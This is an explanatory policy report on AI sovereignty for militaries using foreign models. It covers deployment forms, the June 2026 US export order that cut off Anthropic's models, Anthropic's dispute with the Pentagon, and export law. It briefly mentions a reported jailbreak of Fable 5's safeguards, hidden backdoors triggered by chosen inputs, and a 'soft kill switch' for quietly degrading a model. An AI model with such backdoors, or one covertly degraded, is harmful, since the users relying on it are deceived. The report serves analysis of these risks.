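# AI sovereignty and models that cross borders: confidentiality, integrity and trust in defence and allied use

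## What does sovereignty mean for an AI model that comes from abroad?

AI sovereignty is a state's lasting ability to decide how artificial intelligence is built, run and governed within its jurisdiction. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) traces the spread of the phrase to early 2024, when the American chip designer Nvidia began promoting to governments the idea that every country needs its own AI. The underlying worry is older and comes from arguments over who controls the internet, telecoms networks and personal data.

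Most states use AI models made abroad. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which the United States and China have about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) and all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models. Relying on foreign models is especially difficult for armed forces, because they want to run them on secret data, share the results with allies, and still have access to them in a war. Access can be cut off, as happened in June 2026, when a United States export order led the American developer Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every user in the world.

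### What crosses the border

A large AI model is a file of numbers called weights, or parameters, which computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone who has the finished weights can alter the model or run it to get answers, which is called inference. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, and a ministry might use it to adapt a general model to its own language or to the vocabulary of naval logistics. A closed model is one whose weights the supplier keeps to itself or releases only under licence. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, but a large one needs a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on sixty-four or more AI chips. To run such a model itself,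 a state needs those computers as well as the weights.

A model differs from an exported radar or aircraft in ways that matter to both the exporter and the buyer. An exporter can count aircraft, but a copy of a model's weights is identical to the original, costs almost nothing to make and leaves the original in place. A theft may therefore go unnoticed, and nobody can recall the copies. Woodward and Rogoyski compare open-weight models with encryption software, whose export the United States restricted in the 1990s. The knowledge spread anyway through academic publication and open-source code, and the United States had lifted most of the restrictions by 2000.

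A model's weights also carry information about its training data. *Reconciling exports and sovereignty in the context of AI-enabled systems*, a position paper from the French defence company Thales (Addad, Blanchette et al.), describes three attacks that exploit this. Model inversion tries to reconstruct training samples from a model's answers. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training set, and property inference extracts general features of the whole set. Military datasets often contain more than a model needs, such as the characteristics of a sensor or the place and date of a mission. Fine-tuning on new data before handing the model over does not reliably remove traces of the original data. The buyer of a target-recognition model may therefore be able to learn something about the army whose data trained it.

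Unlike the buyer of a machine, the user of a model may have only a connection to it, with the weights held in another country. Conversely, a supplier's weights may sit in a foreign army's computer room that none of the supplier's employees will ever enter. Dealings between the two also continue after the sale. Addad and colleagues stress that a model's performance can degrade as conditions change, so it needs retraining on fresh operational data, which the user has and the developer wants.

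### Four parties to one answer

The producer state is the state whose law binds a model's developer. The recipient state is the state that uses a model developed under another state's law. The supplier is the company that develops the model or delivers it to the user, and the host is whoever operates the computers it runs on.

A German example shows how control over a foreign model can be divided. In September 2025 OpenAI (2025) and the German software company SAP announced "OpenAI for Germany", a service for public-sector employees planned to launch in 2026. It was to run on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's Azure technology. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and SAP to Launch 'OpenAI for Germany' in 2026* reported plans to expand Delos to 4,000 AI chips for the service.

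Suppose a ministry in Berlin sends a draft regulation to a service of this kind. The ministry decides who may use the service, which documents go in and what happens to the answer. The host operates the machines on German soil and under German law, but depends on Microsoft for the underlying technology. OpenAI decides which model the ministry gets, because its models are proprietary and, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, adopters cannot retrain them independently. The United States government owns none of the machines, but OpenAI has to obey its orders, and this control can override the others. In June 2026, businesses that used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and not on the platforms.

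*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report of the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, describes the 2024 partnership between Microsoft and G42, an AI conglomerate aligned with the government of the United Arab Emirates. G42 owns the physical infrastructure, while Microsoft has operational control, provides the cloud services and carries the compliance duties under the deal's "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". The Emirates have the buildings and hardware at home but have ceded many decisions about governance and security.

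*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty (2026)* distinguishes legal sovereignty, which is formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to observe, decide and act across the system as it runs. The Emirati deal is strong on part of legal sovereignty but weak on operational sovereignty.

### Competing definitions

Sovereignty classically means supreme authority within one's territory, as the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, notes. No government has that authority over AI if AI means the whole "stack" of minerals, energy, chips, data centres, data, models, applications and the people who understand them. Definitions of AI sovereignty differ mainly in how they deal with this.

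Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, defines strong AI sovereignty as having an AI stack built solely from domestic sources, and weak AI sovereignty as having one over which trusted allies keep some control. Frazier thinks that most states had settled for the weak kind but will drift towards the strong, and that military uses will crowd out civilian ones as they do. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), draws a similar line between "harder" notions (self-sufficiency) and "softer" ones (some strategic control over one's dependencies). According to the paper, the hard version is out of reach for most countries, and the soft one may give a false sense of security because vendors keep their leverage.

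Thales supplies the longest list. Addad and colleagues define AI sovereignty as the sustained ability of a nation, or a group of nations, to govern AI independently within its borders, along four dimensions:

- technological, meaning mastery of hardware, software and expertise;
- regulatory, meaning a legal framework of one's own and some defence against the reach of foreign law;
- economic, meaning control over commercial exploitation and support for national champions;
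- geopolitical, meaning influence over international standards, with language and culture included.

Thales sets out four pillars of sovereignty for buyers of defence systems: client autonomy, information confidentiality, AI trustworthiness and reliable performance. The pillars reflect its position as a seller of such systems, since all four are qualities that a contractor can build into a product and charge for. They don't cover whether the contractor's own government will allow deliveries to continue, which no contractor can settle.

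Tanner and colleagues treat sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions and reject self-sufficiency as the goal. They find full-stack sovereignty structurally infeasible for almost any country because a handful of firms and states dominate the critical layers. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which governments map their dependencies layer by layer, diversify suppliers and partners, and insist on systems that can work with one another. For each layer, a government should ask whether its loss would block everything above it, whether policy could improve matters within three to five years, whether real alternative suppliers exist, and whether contracts or design choices could reduce the remaining exposure. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all benefit from interdependence, are donors to Brookings, which published the report. The report states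 that donations did not influence its findings. Woodward and Rogoyski, who had no outside funding, also conclude that frontier training is out of reach for nearly everyone, so the central finding does not depend on trusting that statement.

Those two ask which capabilities a state controls, at which layer of the stack, and at what cost, rather than treating sovereignty as a single condition. They separate sovereignty over training, which they consider unrealistic outside the two producers, from sovereignty over inference, meaning domestically controlled computers that serve open-weight or licensed models. With sovereignty over inference alone, a state can keep a model running after a foreign supplier withdraws its service.

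These authors disagree partly about allies. Under Frazier's weak sovereignty, a country can share control with a trusted ally and still count as sovereign, and under managed interdependence, alliances are the remedy. The June 2026 order, which at first had no exemptions for allies, is a reason not to rely too comfortably on either. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop held that month, records that the main reaction abroad was alarm at an American "kill switch". The memo suggests "AI agency" as the better term, meaning a country's ability to carry out choices in line with its own interests.

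They also disagree about whether buying can produce sovereignty. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told governments at a summit in India that they could have sovereignty at once by adopting the American stack, with everything "within your borders, under your control". *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, a commentary on United States policy by consensusdrift, summarises the offer as American companies building the stack and the customer owning it. That is true of chips and open weights but doubtful for a closed model, which the customer licenses. Governments that are not selling anything differ just as widely. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) contrasts the European Union, which proposes to restrict foreign cloud providers from sensitive work, with Malaysia, which hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres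 so that it can always leave one for the other. Malaysia's policy also exposes machines on its soil to two foreign legal systems.

This section's definition of sovereignty draws on the Thales paper for the idea of a lasting ability to decide. It leaves out the paper's national champions because a state can have a flourishing AI company and still lose the model its army uses overnight. The idea that a state holds this ability to varying degrees at each layer of the technology stack comes from Woodward and Rogoyski. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) similarly asks policymakers to talk about "partial sovereignty", since actual technology stacks are hybrids.

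For armed forces there is a narrower notion that cares less about where a model came from. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI (2026)* defines decision sovereignty as a state's authoritative control over six things:

1. which outputs may inform which operational actions;
2. how tasks pass between models, fallbacks and human reviewers;
3. which version runs, and when it changes;
4. the rules on refusals, escalation and permitted uses;
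5. the logs and records that allow a later review;
6. final approval, above all where force is involved.

On this view, a military can use foreign models extensively, provided that the state controls the software and procedures that govern their use. The argument is sound for a model that the military can replace, but weaker for a closed model reached over a network, because the supplier sets the version and much of the refusal behaviour. And if every available model comes from one producer state, the military may one day lose access to all of them, however well designed its own controls are.

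### What each side needs to protect

Security engineers judge a system by its confidentiality, integrity and availability. For an AI model, confidentiality means keeping weights, data, questions and answers from anyone not entitled to them. Integrity is assurance that a model and its data are what their provider says they are, and that nobody has altered them. Availability is assurance that the model will be there when the user needs it. Addad and colleagues add ownership, which covers the theft or misuse of the knowledge in a model. Supplier and recipient both want all four, but for different things.

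Confidentiality protects the supplier's model weights and the recipient's documents, fine-tuning data and questions. Questions alone can be revealing, since a run of queries about one stretch of coast shows where a staff is planning. The two sides' interests conflict because an ordinary computer has to hold both the weights and the question in readable form to answer it, so whoever runs the computer can in principle read both. Suppliers also want to see how customers use a model so they can catch misuse and improve the product. The Thales paper lists access to operational data among suppliers' expectations, while both states expect strong guarantees against unauthorised use of that data.

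Recipients and suppliers want different checks on a model's integrity. A recipient fears a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. It would like to examine the weights and the model's provenance, meaning the record of where the model and its training data came from and who changed them. Few suppliers of closed models will want to disclose that much. They fear tampering after delivery, since a user with the weights can train the safeguards out. Addad and colleagues also report that states of origin expect to understand a system's performance before export and possibly to adapt it, so a recipient may be right to suspect that its version is inferior to the one the producer's own army has.

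The hardest conflict is over availability. The recipient wants the model to work in a crisis, without a connection, for as long as the equipment around it stays in service. The producer state wants its agreements with the recipient strictly enforced, which may mean being able to stop the model. A remote shut-off protects the producer, but the recipient has to plan against its use. Engineering cannot fully satisfy both, so they have to negotiate who can shut the model off and on what terms.

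Ownership deserves more attention. If a navy fine-tunes a foreign model on its own sonar recordings, the new weights combine the supplier's work with the navy's. The supplier will want to trace copies and assert its rights, while the navy will want to keep the model after the contract ends. The producer state may expect a share too. The Thales paper lists direct or indirect benefits from improvements gained through use abroad among the things states of origin expect from an export.

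### Six forms of deployment

A recipient state can get access to a model in six main ways, which differ in who holds the weights and who runs the computers.

| Form | What it is | Who holds the weights | Who runs the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet | Users send questions to a closed model through a website or programming interface and receive the answers. | The supplier | The supplier or its cloud partner, often abroad |
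| A foreign company's "sovereign cloud" | A foreign cloud company, alone or with a local partner, offers models from data centres under special controls on location, access and encryption keys. | The supplier or the cloud company | The foreign company or its local partner |
| Licensed closed weights | The supplier delivers a closed model under licence, for use on the recipient's own computers. | The recipient has a copy, perhaps an encrypted one | The recipient |
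| Open weights run at home | The recipient downloads a public model and runs it, with or without fine-tuning. | Anyone | The recipient |
| A model trained jointly by allies | Several states contribute data or training work to one model. | The participants, as they agree | Each ally, or a shared centre |
| A national model | A state or a domestic company trains a model under the state's own law. | The state or the company | A domestic host |

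"Sovereign cloud" covers the widest range of arrangements. Meinhardt and colleagues sort the offers of Microsoft, Google and Amazon into three tiers. In the lowest, the American company owns and runs everything and adds technical controls, such as encryption keys that the customer keeps outside the company's cloud. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, which implies that such an order could come. In the middle tier, a local firm operates the cloud with the American company's technology. One example is S3NS in France, which runs on Google's cloud and is majority-owned by Thales, so Thales sells a version of the sovereignty that its own paper defines. The top tier is disconnected from the provider's global network and in some cases air-gapped, meaning physically cut off from outside networks. When the recipient's own staff operate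 an air-gapped installation, running a closed model on it is hard to distinguish from licensing closed weights.

The distinction between a national model and an open-weight one is just as unclear. Woodward and Rogoyski report that most countries without the means to compete at the frontier fine-tune open-weight models on local data, at a fraction of the cost of training from scratch. The resulting model may have a national name, use the national language and run in a national data centre, even though a company in California or Hangzhou trained the original weights.

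## Who can cut off or restrict a foreign model after it is in use?

A state without its own copy of a model's weights depends on others to keep the model running. The producer state can forbid the service by law, the supplier can refuse certain uses, and an enemy can strike the data centre, all of which happened in 2026.

### The order of 12 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding unknown software flaws that the US government began to treat the release of such models as a security matter. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give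 the government access to these models for up to thirty days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", whom they may choose together with officials. The scheme is voluntary, and a clause bars using it to authorise a compulsory licence.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with added safeguards meant to make it fit for general use. Mythos 5 went only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure operators. On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately notifies a particular company that it needs an export licence, with immediate effect and without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, had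 used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. This one required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreign citizens on Anthropic's own staff in the United States.

Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept running.

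The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the cause. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports the government's version, as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He likened the jailbreak to a working cyber weapon. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that officials had offered only verbal evidence and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read and repair a particular codebase. According to Anthropic, this turned up a few minor flaws, all already known, which other public models could also find.

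Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026), which covered the hearing, reports no findings from that evaluation. Kessler added that BIS had not consulted other departments through the usual interagency review, because an is-informed letter does not require one. So an allied government could not have counted on the State Department or the Pentagon to speak up for it before the letter went out.

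Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises a second letter that Lutnick sent on 26 June. The letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the model that ordinary customers used, stayed unavailable until the department withdrew the order on 30 June. S&P Global calls the outcome a partial reversal, while lawyers for one affected customer describe international access as restored.

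### What legal authority did the department have?

According to Mayer Brown, an American law firm, the department cited two grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows it to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

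Neither ground fits easily. "Technology" in export law means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the department did not name the item for which Fable or Mythos was needed. The military-intelligence rule applies to a list of countries, but the department used it to require a licence for Canadians, Britons and everyone else. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give a basis for concern about hostile intelligence services, but it found no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that concern.

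The bigger change was to treat remote use as an export. When someone in Paris queries a model in Virginia, the question and answer cross the border but the weights stay in Virginia. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export so long as no technology or source code is transferred. The cloud industry relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The department now treated access through a programming interface as a "release" of controlled technology. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which is how the letter could cover a Canadian engineer in San Francisco.

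In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that a control of this kind might cover. Control over the weights fits the law best, but it would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. It would bar Anthropic's foreign researchers, possibly including people needed to repair the flaw. Control over dangerous answers is arguable, since an answer that helps someone mount a cyberattack might count as information needed to use a controlled tool. A ban on all foreign access goes furthest, and the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak for anything less to work, which was the very point in dispute. (The rules for sending the weights themselves abroad are a separate matter,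 which a later section covers.)

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and sued the United States in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. Legion dropped the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, after access returned, according to its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on whether remote use is an export, so the department can claim again that it is.

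### Trusted partners and unreleased models

The order lasted only eighteen days, but other developers took note of it. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, it was releasing the model first to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a general release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites these events to argue that the executive order's voluntary scheme is voluntary in name only.

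The Center is a Washington think tank critical of the administration, but an administration official has said much the same. Asked in July whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's pathway.

The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August. *The Many Open Questions*, by Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center's article, found it still unpublished in mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it barred developers from sharing models with other governments. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the American scheme, in which the threshold itself is classified, with the European Union's AI Act. The EU's AI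 Office can also demand access to a model, but under published articles that a company can read and contest.

The answer to the last of Conner's questions soon mattered to Britain. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release, and had helped to probe Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give the institute new models before release. In October the British press reported that the administration had reversed the request. The request covered models that were not yet in use, so it did not cut off any existing service. But a state that cannot test a model before release has less information when deciding whether to rely on it. Britain nearly lost the chance to test new models early because of a request with no published rule behind it, and its access now seems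 to depend on the same kind of informal decision.

### A kill switch aimed at allies?

European politicians read the June order as proof that a "kill switch" exists. The French deputy Philippe Latombe said it disproved claims that Washington would never order a general disruption of digital services in Europe. Bruno Retailleau, on the French right, warned that others can unplug a dependent nation overnight, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of a digital colony. A European Commission spokesman said the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty.

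*The Anthropic episode*, by Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, collects these reactions and disagrees with them. Christakis had criticised the order for sorting people by nationality, since it shut out French hospital defenders but left American criminals unrestricted. The paper answers the "kill switch" reading by noting that officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. When Anthropic did not, the administration had few legal tools to use. The emergency economic powers act requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is designed to make companies produce things, not recall them. No agency can recall AI software as the Food and Drug Administration can seek to remove a drug. Export controls were available immediately, but they apply to foreigners.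 On this account, the order distinguished by nationality because export controls do, and its effects fell as heavily on Americans as on anyone else.

This explanation of the motive is more convincing than the alternative, because a government that wanted to cut Europe off would be unlikely to start by asking for a worldwide withdrawal. If there was a hidden motive, it was more likely a grudge against Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court, than hostility to Europe. Christakis allows for the possibility of such a grudge.

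The argument is less reassuring for allies than it seems, for two reasons. The exemption of 26 June went to American organisations, so for the last four days of the order some Americans had Mythos 5 while allied defenders waited. And Americans lost access on 12 June only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. A defence ministry in Warsaw or Tokyo is easy to identify as foreign from its contract, address and dedicated servers. If suppliers learn to verify nationality, or serve foreign governments through separate "sovereign" installations, the next order of this kind could cut off foreigners alone. Under the law that Christakis describes, foreigners are the easiest users to cut off, whatever officials intend.

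Christakis accepts that Europe depends on foreign models. One government withdrew a leading capability worldwide, reportedly after a ninety-minute ultimatum based on undisclosed evidence. But Christakis warns against concluding that Europe is better off without such models, because banks, hospitals and cloud companies need them to find and fix security holes before attackers exploit them. RUSI expects many states to hedge, either by trying to build their own models or by relying more on open-weight ones. In Britain, a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Relying on open weights often means using Chinese models, since Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family on the main public repository.

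### The precedent of GPS and Galileo

Europe has faced this choice before, over satellite navigation. The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and let civilians everywhere use it, but deliberately degraded the civilian signal so that an ordinary receiver could be wrong by as much as a hundred metres. The armed forces of NATO allies could use the accurate encrypted signal. President Clinton ended the degradation, known as Selective Availability, in May 2000, but the United States kept the ability to deny the signal in particular regions. In 2002 the EU's governments agreed to build their own system, Galileo, which began its first services in December 2016.

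The Europeans committed to Galileo even after the United States had improved the GPS signal, because a foreign military still controlled it. They did not need to believe that Washington meant them harm. By that standard, the June 2026 argument over intent does not matter to a defence planner, and the "kill switch" camp is right about what does, which is foreign control. The same history is also a reason not to be alarmed, since the United States never cut its European allies off from GPS, and European forces still use it alongside Galileo.

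Allies were better off under GPS in one respect, because the degradation was announced, its size was known, and allied armed forces had their own tier of service. In June 2026 no such tier existed, and allies learned of the order from the company it was addressed to. Selective Availability also shows that a supplier state can weaken a service without ending it. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes the equivalent for AI as a "soft kill switch", in which the producer state has the supplier slow the answers, quietly reduce the model's accuracy, or replace the best version with an older one. Users could easily measure the hundred-metre GPS error against a surveyed point. It would be harder to detect that a model had become slightly worse at reading radar images, because its answers vary anyway.

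Galileo, the European remedy, would also be harder to copy for AI. A navigation satellite does the same job for a decade or more, so one large investment buys lasting independence. A national model falls behind the frontier within months and needs replacing, so an AI equivalent of Galileo would require new spending every year. Partners in a jointly owned system can also restrict access to it. Britain helped pay for Galileo but lost its place in the encrypted service for governments after leaving the EU. It then planned its own system and abandoned the plan in 2020.

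### What the supplier's terms allow

Companies can restrict a military's use of their products without an order from their government. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones sent to attack Russian warships off Crimea lost their satellite link and washed ashore. Gupta attributes this to Elon Musk's decision not to activate his company's Starlink network in the area, which Ukraine could not compel him to change. Suppliers of AI models set limits through their terms of use, and in 2026 the largest dispute over such terms was between Anthropic and the US government.

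American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 and a version called Claude Gov since March 2025. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth required such a clause in all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February and threatened either to label the company a supply chain risk or to compel it under the Defense Production Act. That afternoon, before the deadline expired, President Trump ordered every federal agency to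 stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

Anthropic's case was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also said that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the department move to another vendor.

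The department argued that no company should have a veto over operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic had proposed, at a December 2025 meeting, that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to it. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, makes the general point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or place conditions on critical technology is an operational risk even when the vendor intends no sabotage.

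Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached different results. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism and had no reasonable basis for fearing sabotage. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the department under the other statute, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

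The wording of the two laws partly explains this. The statute in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The one in Washington also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" it, and the judges there held that this requires no malice. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm critical of the ruling, reports that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

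On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the request was still pending in early December. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned panels that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation still stands. Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which Freedom Bunker reposted from another outlet.

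For a foreign ministry, the most useful part of the litigation is the undisputed evidence about what a supplier can do. Commercial Claude is restricted by its training, by live safeguards that can detect and sometimes block a request, and by the usage policy. On the department's systems, Anthropic could not see the questions or intervene through the monitoring that remained. It could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and the department would test any new version before using it. The two disputed limits were written promises, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

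Which restrictions apply depends heavily on how the model is deployed. A foreign ministry that uses a commercial service over the internet is subject to all three layers, and the supplier can change them overnight. In 2025 the American disease-control agency had some requests refused because it was using the commercial model, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. A ministry with an installed copy is subject only to its contract and the refusals trained into the model. If the supplier cuts it off, it keeps the model it has but gets no newer ones.

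OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth's January instruction applied to all AI contracts, so the agreement presumably allows any lawful use. It reportedly also included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a memo to staff as "safety theater". If OpenAI operates this layer itself, it may restrain the department more than Anthropic's clauses did, because software can block a request, which a contract clause cannot do. In May the department announced agreements for its classified networks with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and others. It could do without one supplier because it had several others at home, all subject to American law. Some militaries design their systems so that they can swap one model for another, but an ally's alternatives are mostly American too, or Chinese.

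The Washington court accepted that the ability to manipulate a model can, by itself, make its maker a national security risk. European politicians applied the same reasoning to the United States in the argument about June, and Christakis answered by pointing to intent. If the Pentagon may treat an American company's control over a model as a danger without proof of malice, an ally can reasonably take the same view of the American government.

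The designation can also affect companies abroad through their contracts. Companies that work for the American government may have to report where they use Anthropic's products in that work, and stop using them there if the department tells them to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises firms outside the United States to check for such use too. A European arms maker with a Pentagon subcontract could therefore have to remove Claude from the American part of its business, even if its own defence ministry has no objection to it.

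### Where the computers stand

A model's hosting location can expose it to attack by people who have no legal claim on it. During the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure and notes that the same buildings served clients on different sides of world politics. A customer of these data centres could lose service because of a war to which its own state was not a party.

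Data centres on national soil are less secure than is commonly assumed. Domestic hosting helps against a foreign court order or an unwelcome foreign operator, but it does not protect against missiles. A small state that puts its only AI cluster in one city gives an enemy a single target. The Gulf states hosted American cloud companies partly to gain a place in the AI economy, and in wartime the data centres became targets within reach of Iranian drones.

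Whoever holds a model's weights can easily guard against physical attack by keeping copies in several places, but the chips to run them are expensive. A ministry could keep an encrypted copy with an ally and rent capacity there in an emergency, though it would have to trust another host. A user of a closed model over the internet cannot make such a copy and has to rely on the supplier to move the service, which may be quick if the supplier has data centres on several continents. In a physical attack, the customer of a large foreign cloud can therefore be better placed than a state with one sovereign data centre, but that customer is more exposed to an order like the one of 12 June. A military that worries about both dangers needs its own copy of some model, even a weaker one, on machines in more than one place. If the supplier delivers that copy in encrypted form, the state also needs to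 know who holds the key, because whoever holds it can stop the model by withholding it.

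## What rules govern the transfer of a model to another country?

A supplier may need a licence from its own government before giving a foreign ministry a copy of a model or the key that decrypts one. American licensing law matters most, because the leading closed models are American and the law still applies to American parts, data and chips after they leave the country.

### Civil goods and defence articles

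The United States has two export-control regimes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technical data.

Under the EAR, an exporter first checks whether the regulations cover the item. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) lists four kinds of item they can cover: American items, items leaving the United States, foreign products with more than a set share of American content, and foreign products made directly with certain American technology or equipment. Published software is generally exempt, so anybody may download an American open-weight model without a licence. The exporter then looks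 for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and its own licence requirements by destination. Most unlisted items can go almost anywhere. Finally, the exporter checks the buyer and the intended use, since even an unlisted item can need a licence if the buyer is a sanctioned company or a Russian military intelligence service.

The ITAR covers articles on the US Munitions List, the "technical data" needed to design, build, operate or repair them, and "defence services", meaning help with them that Americans give foreigners. Almost every export needs the State Department's approval, even to a NATO ally, unless a specific exemption applies. According to National Law Review's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* (2026), a model's code, weights or training data can count as technical data if a company designs or adapts the model for a listed weapon or builds it into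 one. The department is also unlikely to treat software that identifies targets or guides a weapon as a separate commercial product.

| Model | Likely American regime | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A general language model with open weights | Neither | Its developer has published it |
| A general language model with closed weights | EAR | It has civil and military uses |
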